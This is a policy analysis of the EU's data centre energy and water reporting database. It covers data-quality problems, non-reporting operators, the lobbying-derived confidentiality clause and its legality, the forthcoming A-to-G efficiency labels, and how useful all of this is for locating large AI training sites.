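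Passing the tests proves little, because the accepted ranges are so wide. Power density could be anywhere from 0.02 to 200 kW per square metre. The hypothetical 20 MW site in the previous section has 5 kW per square metre, so its operator could report 40 times the true power, or 1/250 of it, and still pass. A separate check required a site's annual energy use in kilowatt-hours to be at least as large as its installed IT power in kilowatts. A site would pass if it used as much energy in the whole year as it would in one hour at full power, and about twenty sites failed.

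Some unusual values are correct. A site may have a very high PUE in its first months because it runs its cooling and charges its batteries while the computer rooms are nearly empty. The consultants accepted such values where the rest of the record explained them. In other cases they trusted people they interviewed from the industry over the record. These interviewees said that the average for backup generators, 193,094 kWh per site, was far from reality.

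For anyone interested in AI, the larger problem is that the consultants did not test the server, storage and data traffic fields, which come closest to describing the machines. They left them out because they didn't need them for the four efficiency ratios. The report's only comment on the quality of these fields is that the server capacity measure may be too vague to capture servers built around GPUs, which is one of the possible reasons it gives for inconsistent data.

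Colocation operators, who run 54% of the reporting sites, find the server and storage fields especially hard to fill in. Their tenants often hold the data, and contracts may forbid the operator to share it without consent. These operators could submit partial figures in the first two rounds, so even entries from those years that look complete could be based on estimates.

### Checks on the reports

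In mid-2025 the database had no automated validation. The Commission planned to add format and logic checks, with hard limits that block impossible values and soft limits that prompt the operator to recheck the entry. Some national schemes already had hard limits and had experts review outliers. Such a system would probably warn an operator who entered a figure in watts instead of kilowatts.

Many of the errors look like honest mistakes. At a workshop in March 2025, 75% of the 71 people who answered a poll called the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult. In a much smaller survey, five of nine respondents found the indicator definitions unclear. The Commission's current guidance for operators dates from September 2025, after the second reporting deadline.

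Better software and guidance won't catch an operator who wants to mislead. If the owner of a 60 MW site reported 20 MW and divided its figures for energy, water and floor area by three, every ratio would look normal. An authority would need an outside record, such as an electricity bill, or a visit to find the error. The 2024 Regulation doesn't require an independent auditor to check a report before the operator submits it. The measurement records that operators must keep could help, but only if an authority asks for them.

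### Why operators don't report

Commission officials told the consultants that no comprehensive registry of data centre operators exists across the member states. The database was the first attempt at a complete list, and the Commission can't tell from it alone which operators are missing. Officials can send reminders to the operators they know and ask trade associations to pass the message on.

National governments caused some of the gaps in the first round. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline for sending their data, though most of it arrived later. Ireland struggled to set up a collection system and had 18 reports from an estimated 123 data centres. An Irish government spokesperson said officials were discussing improvements with the industry and the Commission, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*.

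National law also came late. France transposed the directive with an act of 30 April 2025, two weeks before the second reporting deadline, and a decree of 29 December 2025, according to Jones Day's *Green Data Centers*. Spain still had only a draft decree in 2026. Late transposition does not fully explain low reporting, though. Half of the estimated French sites reported in the first round, before France had passed either text, because the 2024 Regulation binds operators directly. But the Regulation sets no fine, and the directive leaves penalties to the member states, so an operator in a country without implementing rules might face no sanction for ignoring the deadline.

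The consultants found that some national schemes include penalties for failing to report. But the Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that tracks how companies power their data centres, wrote in 2025 that it knew of no consequences for operators who did not report. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that fails to implement the directive, but the directive does not let it fine data centre owners. Even if the Commission won such a case, new entries would reach the database only after the government had changed its law and started to enforce it.

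Dietrich (2026), who directs sustainability research at the Uptime Institute, wrote in *Final action on EED rating/label expected on June 10, 2026* that many operators had withheld all or part of the required data because they classed it as business confidential. Dietrich wants the Commission to define which figures qualify. The legal case for withholding data looks weak, because the directive's exception for trade secrets concerns what an operator must publish, and the 2024 Regulation already keeps the reports of individual sites secret. Operators may still doubt that the secrecy will last, especially with a public label on the way. Sources told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission fears operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site.

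The gaps also give the industry an argument against the next step, which is to set performance standards. DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called this premature and potentially harmful in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), and asked for a phased, evidence-based approach. Operators supply the evidence, so those who want to delay standards have little reason to report quickly.

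### Whether the missing centres are large

Nobody has established how big the missing data centres are. If they were mostly small sites near the threshold, the database would be more useful for finding AI training than the 35% suggests. The available evidence suggests that they are not mostly small, though some of it is weaker than it first appears.

German operators reported using 4.6 TWh in 2023, while the German economy ministry estimated 20 TWh for 2024. Small server rooms and unlisted data centres probably account for a good part of the gap, because the ministry's estimate covers "data centres and smaller IT installations", and the smaller installations don't have to report. The best-known argument about these figures, in the Green Web Foundation's *An E.E.D. update*, attributes the gap to sites that should have reported but didn't. Around 70% of the expected sites had reported, so the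 foundation inferred that the remaining 30% must use most of the energy. If the 121 missing sites really used the other 15.4 TWh, each would use 127 GWh a year on average, nine times as much as the average site that did report. A few very large sites could use that much, but it is unlikely that all 121 average it.

The difference is smaller for the EU as a whole. The reporting sites used 18 GWh each on average. If the 1,429 missing sites used the rest of the estimated 57.9 TWh, they averaged 31 GWh. This calculation has the same weakness as the German one, because the estimate also includes energy used at sites outside the 2,199.

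The Green Web Foundation found no sign of a large Google data centre north of Amsterdam in the data that the Dutch government published. For a nearby Microsoft site, it found a limited disclosure with much of the content blacked out. In the first reporting round, only one Dutch site reported more than 10 MW of installed IT power.

At least one large Dutch site seems to have reported its water use but not its energy use. The average Dutch WUE was 0.66 cubic metres per MWh, calculated only from sites that gave figures for both water and IT energy. Dutch sites reported 575 GWh of total energy, which at their average PUE of 1.39 means about 414 GWh of IT energy. At the average WUE, they should have used roughly 273,000 cubic metres of water, but the reported Dutch total is 1,356,000. Nearly 1.1 million cubic metres therefore seem to come from sites that reported water but no usable figure for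 IT energy. At the average WUE for sites above 10 MW, that much water would correspond to about 1,500 GWh of IT energy a year, or an average of about 175 MW. A mistake in one water entry could also explain the gap, but no other large member state has one nearly as large.

Some very large sites do report in full. Across the EU, 55 reporting sites had more than 10 MW of installed IT power, including 22 in Germany and 16 in France. Belgium had only one, but the country's total was 236 MW. Its smaller sites would add up to at most 61 MW if each was at the top of its size category, so the one large site must have at least 175 MW, assuming the operator got the units right.

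The register can confirm that a facility exists, but with gaps like these, a facility's absence is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist. A higher reporting rate wouldn't necessarily fix this, because even at 95%, the 110 data centres still missing could include every large AI training site in Europe. The Commission could count the large sites that are missing by comparing the names in the database with public lists of large data centres, one country at a time. Its consultants couldn't do this because the data they received had no names and gave each site's location only by country.

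## What is published in aggregate and what is kept confidential

The Commission's copy of the database includes the names that its consultants lacked, but the public cannot see any individual entries. The Commission publishes the totals and averages listed in Annex IV of the 2024 Regulation, and Article 5 keeps the underlying reports confidential. In countries with few reporting sites, however, readers can use simple arithmetic on the totals to work out figures that Article 5 protects.

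### How reports become public figures

The Commission publishes figures for each member state and for the whole EU. Both sets include the number of reporting data centres and their total installed IT power, energy use and water use. They also include averages of the four efficiency ratios (PUE, WUE, ERF and REF) for all sites together, for each type of site and for each of five size classes, as well as the number of sites in each class.

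| Size class | Installed IT power |
|---|---|
| Very small | 100–500 kW |
| Small | 500–1,000 kW |
| Medium | 1–2 MW |
| Large | 2–10 MW |
| Very large | Over 10 MW |

The lowest class is for sites that report despite being below the EU's threshold. The top class has no upper limit, so a bank's 12 MW server hall and a 300 MW AI cluster would both count as "very large".

Most fields on the form have no public total. Annex IV leaves out server capacity, storage, data traffic, floor area, drinking water, backup generation and IT energy.

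The averages are weighted by total energy use, so large sites count for more. Take one site that uses 120 GWh a year, of which 100 GWh goes to the computers (a PUE of 1.2), and another that uses 20 GWh, of which 10 GWh goes to the computers (a PUE of 2). The weighted average is

(120 × 1.2 + 20 × 2) ÷ 140 = 1.31.

A simple average would be 1.6, even though the more efficient site uses six-sevenths of the energy. Dividing the combined total energy by the combined IT energy gives another figure, 140 ÷ 110 = 1.27. The published average can never be lower than this pooled figure, so dividing a country's total energy by its published average PUE will tend to underestimate the IT energy (here 106.5 GWh instead of 110).

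ERF and REF don't have this problem, because total energy is the denominator of both. If a country's sites used 800 GWh and had an average REF of 0.6, they reported 480 GWh of renewable energy between them.

As of September 2026, the Commission's figures for 2025 were 20.7 TWh of energy and more than 8 million cubic metres of water (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). The energy total is 47% higher than in the first reporting round. Readers can't tell how much of the increase came from new or busier data centres and how much from operators that had ignored earlier deadlines. The number of reporting sites helps only a little, because one 175 MW site reporting for the first time can add more energy than a hundred sites near the reporting threshold.

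### Working out one site's figures from the totals

Annex IV has one safeguard for small groups. The Commission may show a country's average for a type or size class only if the category contains data from at least three data centres. This rule doesn't cover the national totals, the number of sites in each size class or the averages for the country as a whole.

If a country has only one reporting site, its national figures are that site's figures. If it has two, run by different operators, each operator can subtract its own figures from the totals to get the other's. For instance, if Operator A runs the 20 MW site from the earlier example and Operator B runs the only other reporting site, Operator B can calculate Operator A's figures this way.

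| | Published total | Operator A's own report | Difference (Operator B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | 26 MW | 20 MW | 6 MW |
| Total energy | 192,168 MWh | 147,168 MWh | 45,000 MWh |
| Total water input | 85,056 m³ | 49,056 m³ | 36,000 m³ |

If the published average PUE is 1.27, Operator A can also work out B's PUE:

(1.27 × 192,168 − 1.2 × 147,168) ÷ 45,000 = 1.5.

B's computers therefore used 45,000 ÷ 1.5 = 30,000 MWh, or 57% of what 6 MW of equipment could use in a year. This tells Operator A roughly how busy its only competitor is, and B can work out the same about A. The method also works for the other three ratios.

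Even with three reporting sites, a country's total can reveal one site's figures. The rule counts data centres, not companies, so an operator that runs two of the three can subtract its own figures from the total to get the third site's. Missing fields also make the groups smaller. For example, Greece's power total probably covers only four of its six reporting sites. Statistical offices often also withhold a figure when one or two firms account for most of it, but Annex IV has no such test.

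Outsiders who have no report of their own to subtract from the totals can still learn about individual sites. Belgium's top size class had only one site in the first round, so the Commission may not publish an average PUE for it. But the estimate of at least 175 MW for that site required only the country's total power and the number of sites in each class.

Changes from one year to the next can also reveal a site. If a country goes from eight sites with 40 MW in total to nine sites with 190 MW, and the largest size class gains one site, the added site is probably about 150 MW. It could be new, or it could equally be an existing site that reported for the first time. These changes may be the most useful part of the public figures for anyone looking for AI training sites, though they show only the country and rough size, not the owner or town.

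Readers can sometimes use averages that pass the three-centre test to calculate figures that Annex IV does not make public. If a country has only enterprise and colocation sites, with average PUEs of 1.5 and 1.3, and the national average is 1.35, then the colocation sites must use 75% of the energy, because the averages are weighted by energy. If the Commission rounds to two decimals, this share could be off by about five percentage points. With all three types of site, there are two unknown shares and four ratios from which to calculate them. With all five size classes, there are four unknown shares, so the four ratios are just enough in theory, but rounding and missing fields would probably ruin the result.

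The Commission could keep individual sites' figures confidential by withholding the national totals of countries with very few sites. It would have to withhold the totals of at least two countries, because anyone could calculate a single missing country's totals by subtracting the other 26 countries' totals from the EU totals. It could instead publish ranges, but when Estonia sent ranges, the consultants could not use them.

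The Commission has sometimes published less than Annex IV requires. In April 2026, Schmidt and Joyner wrote that no aggregated Irish data were available for 2023 or 2024, although the consultants' report includes first-round totals for Ireland's 18 reporting sites. Ireland had too many reporting sites for the three-centre rule to explain this.

### Who can read the full record

Article 5 of the 2024 Regulation gives the Commission access to every report, and gives each member state access to the reports from its own territory, so the French government can't use the database to look up a site in Belgium. Only the Commission can use it to add up a company's data centres across several countries.

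The article doesn't specify which departments or agencies may open the reports, so it is unclear whether the Commission's AI Office, for example, could use them. It gives no access to researchers, grid companies or the European Parliament.

The confidentiality clause, Article 5(5), requires the Commission and the member states to keep secret everything they receive about individual data centres. It also affects requests under two access laws. Regulation 1049/2001 lets people request documents from EU institutions, and Directive 2003/4 lets them request environmental information from national authorities. Both laws allow officials to refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests. Officials normally have to consider whether it would, but the clause classes every report as commercially sensitive in advance.

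"All information" includes the name of the data centre. Read literally, the clause stops an official from even confirming that a particular site is in the database. This is odd, because the Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to publish the name, owner and municipality themselves.

However, the clause covers only what operators send to the database. If a water authority holds a permit stating how much a data centre may pump from a river, the clause doesn't make that permit secret.

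### Where the confidentiality clause came from

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2023), a draft dated 11 December 2023, already limited publication to aggregated figures and gave the same access rights to the Commission and member states. It had no confidentiality clause, so officials would have had to apply the ordinary access laws to any request for an individual report.

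On 15 January 2024, the day the public consultation on the draft closed, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) proposed a new paragraph for Article 5 and a recital to justify it. The Commission adopted the paragraph almost word for word in March 2024. Schmidt and Joyner revealed in April 2026 that Microsoft had also proposed an identical paragraph. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, based on joint research with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, sets the texts side by side and traces both the paragraph and Recital 12 to the industry proposals.

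The small differences between the texts matter, though.

| | December 2023 draft | DIGITALEUROPE's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for the public | Aggregated | Aggregated | Aggregated |
| Individual reports | No special rule | Confidential | Confidential |
| Ratios calculated for individual sites | No special rule | Confidential | Not mentioned in the clause |
| Deletion of the reports | No rule | Within two years | No rule |

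The Commission left the calculated ratios out of both the clause and the recital, which suggests the omission was deliberate. It still publishes them only in aggregate, but on a literal reading, the advance classification as commercial information doesn't cover a site's PUE or WUE. A request for only those ratios would therefore have a slightly better case for disclosure. The omission also made it easier to add an exception for the labels later.

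DIGITALEUROPE's proposal to delete reports would have done more lasting damage than keeping them confidential. It would have required the Commission and member states to erase each report within two years of receiving it, and possibly sooner. Every report received by the first deadline would have been gone by 15 September 2026. Even with full access, nobody could then have used the database to track a site's growth over more than two years.

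The industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to drop ten fields from the form, including computer room floor area and all the data traffic fields, although two of its members, Danfoss and Siemens, disagreed with some of the cuts. The Commission kept all but two of the ten, battery time and rated cooling capacity, in the adopted text.

The matching wording is strong evidence of who drafted the clause, but weaker evidence of why the Commission accepted it. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by British barristers who work on environmental information law, points out that the consultation was much wider than these two submissions. The Commission received more than a hundred papers and comments and met national experts in December 2023 and January 2024. A government could also have asked for secrecy. The barristers could not find a detailed explanation for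 the clause.

The Commission was only partly right when it told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The December draft kept individual figures off the public website but contained nothing about refusing requests for them.

### The arguments about trade secrets and security

In a submission quoted by Landmark Chambers, Microsoft warned that competitors and NGOs could use the access laws to get the raw data. It said energy and traffic figures would show rivals where demand was strongest and where to invest. DIGITALEUROPE added that rivals could infer the kind of hardware a site used and the services it offered from its number of racks, especially if they had all the indicators.

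The first point has some merit. The subtraction example shows that a year's energy use, combined with installed power, reveals how busy a site is. An NGO has no commercial use for this, but competitors can also read any figure that officials release to an NGO. The argument about racks is weaker because the adopted form has no field for the number of racks at a site.

Microsoft argued that attackers could use a site's total bandwidth to work out how much traffic they need to overwhelm it. It also said that they could use traffic data more detailed than monthly figures to measure the effect of their attacks, and energy use to find important sites, including discreet ones that hold government data.

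Only some of this applies to the reports that operators file. Those reports are annual, so they contain nothing as detailed as monthly traffic. The point about bandwidth is reasonable, but the Commission's March 2026 draft deletes the traffic fields. If the final text does too, one of the best security arguments for the clause will concern data that operators no longer report. The discreet government sites are a more serious problem, because the directive's defence exemption covers only data centres used exclusively for defence or civil protection. But the Commission could protect such sites individually without keeping the water use of every bank and cloud company secret.

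The Commission could have chosen a narrower rule that kept data storage, processing and traffic figures for individual sites confidential and let officials judge requests for energy and water figures case by case. According to DIGITALEUROPE, a draft report for the Commission in June 2023 had already classed the first three as information that should not be public for individual sites. The group asked for guidance along those lines as a fallback.

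Microsoft has since told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency about data centres and is taking steps to be more open while protecting confidential business information. DIGITALEUROPE did not respond to them. Reporting is compulsory, so the Commission's reported fear that publication would stop operators from complying amounts to an admission that enforcement is weak.

### Whether the clause is lawful

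Most of the legal criticism is based on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, public participation in decisions and access to justice, which the EU joined in 2005. The convention lets authorities withhold commercial information if the law protects it for the sake of a legitimate economic interest, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure.

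Landmark Chambers cites two rulings against blanket secrecy. In one, case C-266/09, a Dutch court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Directive 2003/4 lets a legislature weigh the interests for and against disclosure in advance, through a general law. The Court of Justice answered that authorities must weigh those interests in each case. A legislature may set criteria to help them, but the criteria can't replace that case-by-case examination.

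The other ruling came from the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, which reviews whether countries and the EU keep to the treaty. Slovakia's nuclear regulator had listed information that officials had to keep secret in all circumstances. The committee found that Slovakia broke the convention by declaring whole categories of environmental information confidential with no possibility of release. The EU's confidentiality clause looks very similar to the Slovak approach.

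The Commission could argue in its defence that the clause makes reports confidential "in accordance with" the two access laws, which have their own public interest tests. The clause would then establish only that disclosure would affect commercial interests, and officials would still have to ask whether the public interest outweighs them. But the clause's first sentence requires officials to keep all the information secret, without exceptions, and the Commission itself seems to read it that way. In an early 2025 email obtained by Schmidt and Joyner, a senior Commission figure reminded national authorities that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all information on individual data centres.

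Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the compliance committee, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, argued more narrowly that some of the data may deserve protection, but that officials should decide case by case.

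The public has a stronger right to information on emissions, because the EU rules that apply the convention to the EU's own institutions put the public interest in such information above commercial interests, as Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains. It is less clear whether a data centre's energy use counts as information on emissions, because most of the resulting carbon dioxide is emitted at power stations elsewhere. The argument is easier to make for a site that burns gas in its own turbines. A requester could also argue that EU law on industrial pollution treats heat as an emission, and that nearly all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat, so total energy use is a fair measure of an emission. No ruling cited in this dispute adopts that reasoning.

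AlgorithmWatch also objects that a delegated act may not contradict the directive it implements. The directive requires operators to publish information unless it is a trade secret or otherwise confidential, while the clause treats everything about an individual site as confidential. The Commission answers in Recital 12 that the directive also says the European database should be public "on an aggregated level". That is a good reason to keep individual reports off the website, but it doesn't justify refusing every request for one, because answering a request is different from publishing a database.

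### The letter, the access requests and the complaint

On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, asking her to delete the clause. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that the members relied on the scholars' reasoning and criticised the 2025 email for failing to balance commercial confidentiality against the public interest. Pollet (2026) describes the group as "Greens-heavy" in *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*.

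The letter had little force. The Parliament can block a delegated act during the scrutiny period, but an objection needs a majority of all its 720 members. It also can't strike out a single clause, so to remove this one from the 2026 Regulation, members would have had to reject the whole text, including the labels that many critics of the clause want. The Commission had already signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact, and AlgorithmWatch found that the Commission's spring draft did so.

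The clause has also been used as an argument in German politics. According to research by two campaign groups that AlgorithmWatch cites, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the industry association Bitkom have lobbied the government to treat information on individual data centres as a business secret, arguing that this would bring German law into line with EU law.

Journalists have tested the clause with access requests. *Data Centre Silence* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators and a request to the Commission for a sample of the data. It says the reporters met a "wall of silence".

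In September 2026, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports took the matter to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. Its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) accuses the Commission of breaching all three parts of the convention, both in making the law and in applying it. It argues that people can't take part properly in a decision about a data centre if they don't know how much water existing ones use. It also objects that the new labels show ratios instead of actual consumption.

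The committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint, according to Stanciuc. Admission would only start the review, and the committee can't annul an EU law even if it finds a breach. The EU has also been slow to comply in the past. Transparency International EU counts five findings of non-compliance on access to justice and public participation, two of them still unresolved. A court case could achieve more, because anyone whose request the Commission has refused can challenge the refusal before the EU's General Court and argue there that the clause itself is unlawful.

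Journalists have built a partial substitute for the secret records. In *Revealed*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) present a public database of about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries, with estimates of energy use, water use and emissions for individual sites. They and their partners spent a year compiling it from company statements, planning documents, national databases, commercial sources and satellite images. Irion called it a scandal that journalists had to do this work when the authorities already had the data.

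The journalists' public database weakens the argument that secrecy hides important sites from attackers, since anyone can now find many of them on a map. It doesn't replace the official records, because the Commission holds a year's metered energy and water use for the sites that reported properly, while the journalists had to estimate these figures.

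## Named facilities: operator disclosures, national registers and the label

The confidentiality clause binds only officials and covers only what operators send to the European database. Operators can still publish figures about their own sites, and the Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make them do so. Some governments also publish information on individual data centres. Under the 2026 Regulation, the database is due to issue a public label naming each data centre that reports, starting in August 2027.

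### What operators have to publish

In principle, Annex VII of the directive would be the best public source on large AI sites. It covers a named data centre's municipality, installed power and energy use, which is enough to find the building and estimate how heavily it is used. If every operator published all this information, much of the confidentiality clause would be pointless.

A directive binds governments, so a company only has to publish once national law requires it. The duty to report to the European database comes from the 2024 Regulation, which applies to operators directly. In Spain, where the implementing decree was still a draft in 2026, an operator therefore had to report to the Commission but may not have had to publish anything.

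According to a guide by the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), an industry body, what the public can learn about an individual facility depends on how each member state transposes the directive. The guide contrasts the directive's Annex VII, which calls for publication, with the 2024 Regulation, which keeps individual reports confidential.

The two rules can apply to the same figure, so a data centre's installed power can be published on the operator's website and still be secret in the ministry's files. If an operator published 20 MW but reported 60 MW, an official could ask the operator to explain the difference, but the clause would stop the official from telling anyone else about the 60 MW figure.

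Microsoft's *EU Energy Efficiency Datacenter Disclosure* for Italy is an example of a disclosure under national law. Its stated legal grounds are the directive, the Italian European Delegation Law 2024 (in which parliament instructs the government to implement EU legislation), and an ordinance on data centre reporting and publication. The data are in a spreadsheet attached to the page.

Publishing on separate operator pages makes it awkward to survey a whole country. A researcher would need to know who the operators are to find their pages, and could not tell from one company's page that another had published nothing.

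Like the database, Annex VII does not cover tenants, so an AI developer that rents all its computing has nothing to disclose under it.

The disclosure rules also make an exception for trade secrets. The operator makes the first decision about what counts as one, and an outsider who sees a blank can't judge whether the reason is good. Much of the Dutch data for a Microsoft site north of Amsterdam, for example, was blacked out. With only the name, owner and municipality, someone with access to planning files would still know where to look.

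### National registers

A national register could list every site in one place instead of across scattered web pages. The confidentiality clause may prevent this, depending on how the government gets its data. The clause covers information that operators communicate to the European database, and they may do so through a national scheme. A government that collects the same facts under its own law has a better argument that it can publish them.

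The Netherlands has gone furthest in publishing its reports. Outsiders could search the Dutch data for particular companies' sites, which is how the Green Web Foundation noticed that Google's data centre was missing. The Commission's national totals would not have shown this. But the Dutch data still had gaps in installed IT power, the field that matters most for finding a large cluster.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 created a national register with a lower threshold than the EU's. As passed, the act applies from 300 kW, measured by the site's electrical connection instead of its IT equipment, so it covers a site with 200 kW of servers and 100 kW of cooling. This gives energy officials a fuller picture of small server halls but adds almost no information about AI training, since 200 kW would power about 160 accelerators at the 1.25 kW each assumed earlier.

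For AI, the amount of detail a register gives about each large site matters far more than the number of small sites it includes. The industry's lobbying in Germany is also about this detail. Companies are asking for secrecy, which suggests that German law does not already guarantee it. Their argument about alignment with EU law is only half right, because the directive tells member states to require publication.

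The European Commission knew about the German approach when it designed the label, but chose to put much less information on it. The memorandum to its March 2026 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), lists the German act among the schemes the Commission consulted, along with PEER-DC, a project for a public energy efficiency register of data centres.

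### The label and its classes

The label grades each data centre's PUE and WUE separately from A to G, like the energy label on a fridge. The table gives the March draft's limits, from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026).

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
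| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

Linklaters found both scales unchanged in the July draft. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, a news report of 22 September 2026, gives the same limits for A and G in the adopted text, so the classes in between are probably unchanged too.

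The Commission based the label's class limits partly on the first round of reports, and the limits seem to be centred on those results. The average PUE in that round was 1.36, just inside class D. Dividing the total reported water by the estimated IT energy gives a WUE of about 0.6, on the border between D and E.

CircleID confirms that the adopted label includes the location, the size category, whether the site offers flexibility to the grid and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. The full list of fields below comes from the March draft. Suppose the invented 20 MW data centre from the earlier example reports the same figures for 2026. Its first label would look like this:

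| Item on the label | The invented data centre |
|---|---|
| Name, operator and type | Given in full |
| Location | NUTS3 region |
| Start of operation | Year and month |
| Reporting period | 2026 |
| Size category | Over 10 MW |
| PUE class | B |
| WUE class | C |
| Renewable energy, as a share of total energy | 2.4% generated on site, 13.6% from power purchase agreements, 34.0% from guarantees of origin |
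| Cooling degree days | The figure for its location |
| Functions for the electricity grid | Yes or no |
| Ready for waste heat reuse | Yes |

A QR code links to the copy of the label in the database. The July draft added nuclear power as a separate item, along with an indicator of how far the site's purchases support new generating capacity.

The site's WUE is exactly 0.4, the upper limit for class C. If the meter moves to the rack, as in the July draft, a 1% loss of electricity on the way there would raise the WUE to 0.404 and put the site in class D, even with no change in its water use.

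A "yes" for "ready for waste heat reuse" also doesn't show that a site's heat is reused. The March draft requires equipment to capture the heat and deliver it at the site's boundary, whether or not a heat network exists outside. The invented site sends 14,717 MWh a year to its neighbours, but a site with the same pipework and no customers would also get a "yes".

### What a reader can't learn from the label

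The label leaves out installed IT power, total energy, IT energy, water volume, floor area, and server and storage capacity. It also omits the owner's name, which the operator reports to the database. Neither the label nor the database includes information about accelerators or tenants.

Most of what remains is a ratio, a percentage or a yes-or-no answer, and none of these changes with size. Multiplying every quantity in the invented record by 25 gives a 500 MW data centre that uses about 3.7 TWh a year, nearly a fifth of the 20.7 TWh that the Commission gives as the EU total for 2025. Its PUE would still be 1.2 and its WUE 0.4, its renewable percentages would be the same, and it would be in the same open-ended size category.

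If both sites were filled with AI accelerators at 1.25 kW each, the smaller would have 16,000 and the larger 400,000. At the training speed assumed earlier, the smaller site would take 18 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and the larger about 17 hours.

A 500 MW campus might also get several labels. If its operator reported five data centres of 100 MW each, the database would issue five labels with the same operator and region. A reader could work out that the campus had more than 50 MW in total, but not that it had 500 MW.

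The label describes a large data centre poorly, but it gives a name, which is useful to somebody trying to find AI sites. Only 55 data centres in the EU reported more than 10 MW in the first round, few enough for one person to compare with company announcements, planning files and satellite images.

### Combining labels with the published totals

The labels will also make the Commission's aggregated figures more revealing. Belgium had one data centre above 10 MW in the first round, and the country's totals imply that this site had at least 175 MW. The totals don't identify the site, but if Belgium still has only one data centre above 10 MW when the labels come out, that site's label will give its name and operator, and anybody could match the power estimate to them.

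A new label in the top category could also identify the facility responsible for a sudden jump in a country's installed IT power. This would not require a leak or an access request, because the March draft does not reduce the national totals that the Commission must publish.

In its memorandum to that draft, the Commission argues that the chosen fields respect trade secrets and closely follow the data already public in aggregate. That is true of each label and each total separately, but combining them can reveal more, at least in countries with few large sites.

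Labels should also help identify data centres that haven't reported. Currently, only officials can check whether a particular data centre is in the database. Once the labels are public, a local newspaper could check whether a large data centre nearby has one and, if not, ask the operator why. The operator might have a valid reason, such as the defence exemption or installed IT power below 500 kW, but for a large commercial site, the most likely explanation would be that the operator hadn't reported.

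There may be many such cases. Mereu cites an anonymous Commission official as saying that only half of the 770 data centres required to report did so in 2026. This looks garbled, since 770 is the number that reported in the first round. If the proportion is right, though, hundreds of data centres would have no label in 2027.

The database generates the labels automatically, so they will be only as accurate as the reports they are based on. An operator that confuses units, or reports rated power for a half-empty hall, could put a smaller site in the top size category. Under the March draft, member states have three months to check the data, from the reporting deadline of 15 May to the label date of 15 August.

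### The exception to confidentiality

Publishing labels would break the confidentiality clause as it stands, so the Commission had to amend it. The March draft exempts information that is part of the label, "in the form in which it appears on the label". An official may therefore confirm that a site is in PUE class B and give its size category, but may not release its exact PUE of 1.2 or its size in kilowatts.

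The new clause is drafted a little carelessly. Its first sentence still requires the Commission and member states to keep all information on individual sites confidential, and the exception appears only in the second sentence, on the access laws. Read literally, the first sentence would forbid publishing the labels, which another article requires to be publicly available in all official EU languages. A court is unlikely to read it that way, but the wording shows how little the Commission changed the clause.

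Operators must make the label available electronically to anyone who asks, but they can do this by sending a link to the European database. They may not make or display imitations of the label.

### Legal status and timetable

If the European Commission sent the 2026 Regulation to the Parliament and the Council on the day it published the text, their two-month scrutiny period ended around 21 November 2026. Either institution can extend it by another two months, to late January 2027. By early December, neither an objection nor publication in the Official Journal, where EU laws appear, had been confirmed.

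If nobody objects, the regulation enters into force 20 days after that publication. Until then, the confidentiality clause applies without the exception for labels. Even if the objection period is extended in full, there would be time for the regulation to enter into force before the reports are due on 15 May 2027. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

Each label is valid for a year. If a member state hasn't finished its reporting by 15 August, the old label stays valid under the March draft until the new one is ready, or until 31 December at the latest. The labels will therefore always be somewhat out of date. A cluster that opens in January 2027 gets its first label in August 2028, about nineteen months later.

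### Planned and small data centres

A site can get a label sooner only through a voluntary entry. Under the March draft, the operator of an unfinished data centre may report the figures it expects after two calendar years of operation. Once the site opens, the operator must report actual figures from the first year onwards.

Allowing two years makes sense technically, because a new data centre's early PUE is misleadingly high. But it also lets a developer show investors a label based on a forecast. A site designed for a PUE of 1.2 would be labelled class B and could fall to E in its first report of actual figures. The March draft has no penalty for a wrong forecast, although it requires estimates to be well-founded and reproducible.

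Lenders and public buyers are likely to use the label, and according to Linklaters, the Commission also intends to use the ratings in sustainability assessments under its planned Cloud and AI Development Act. A company that wants public money or a green loan for a new AI campus might therefore want a label before it installs any servers. If it applies for one, the public would learn the project's name, operator and region, but not whether its planned capacity was 20 MW or 500 MW.

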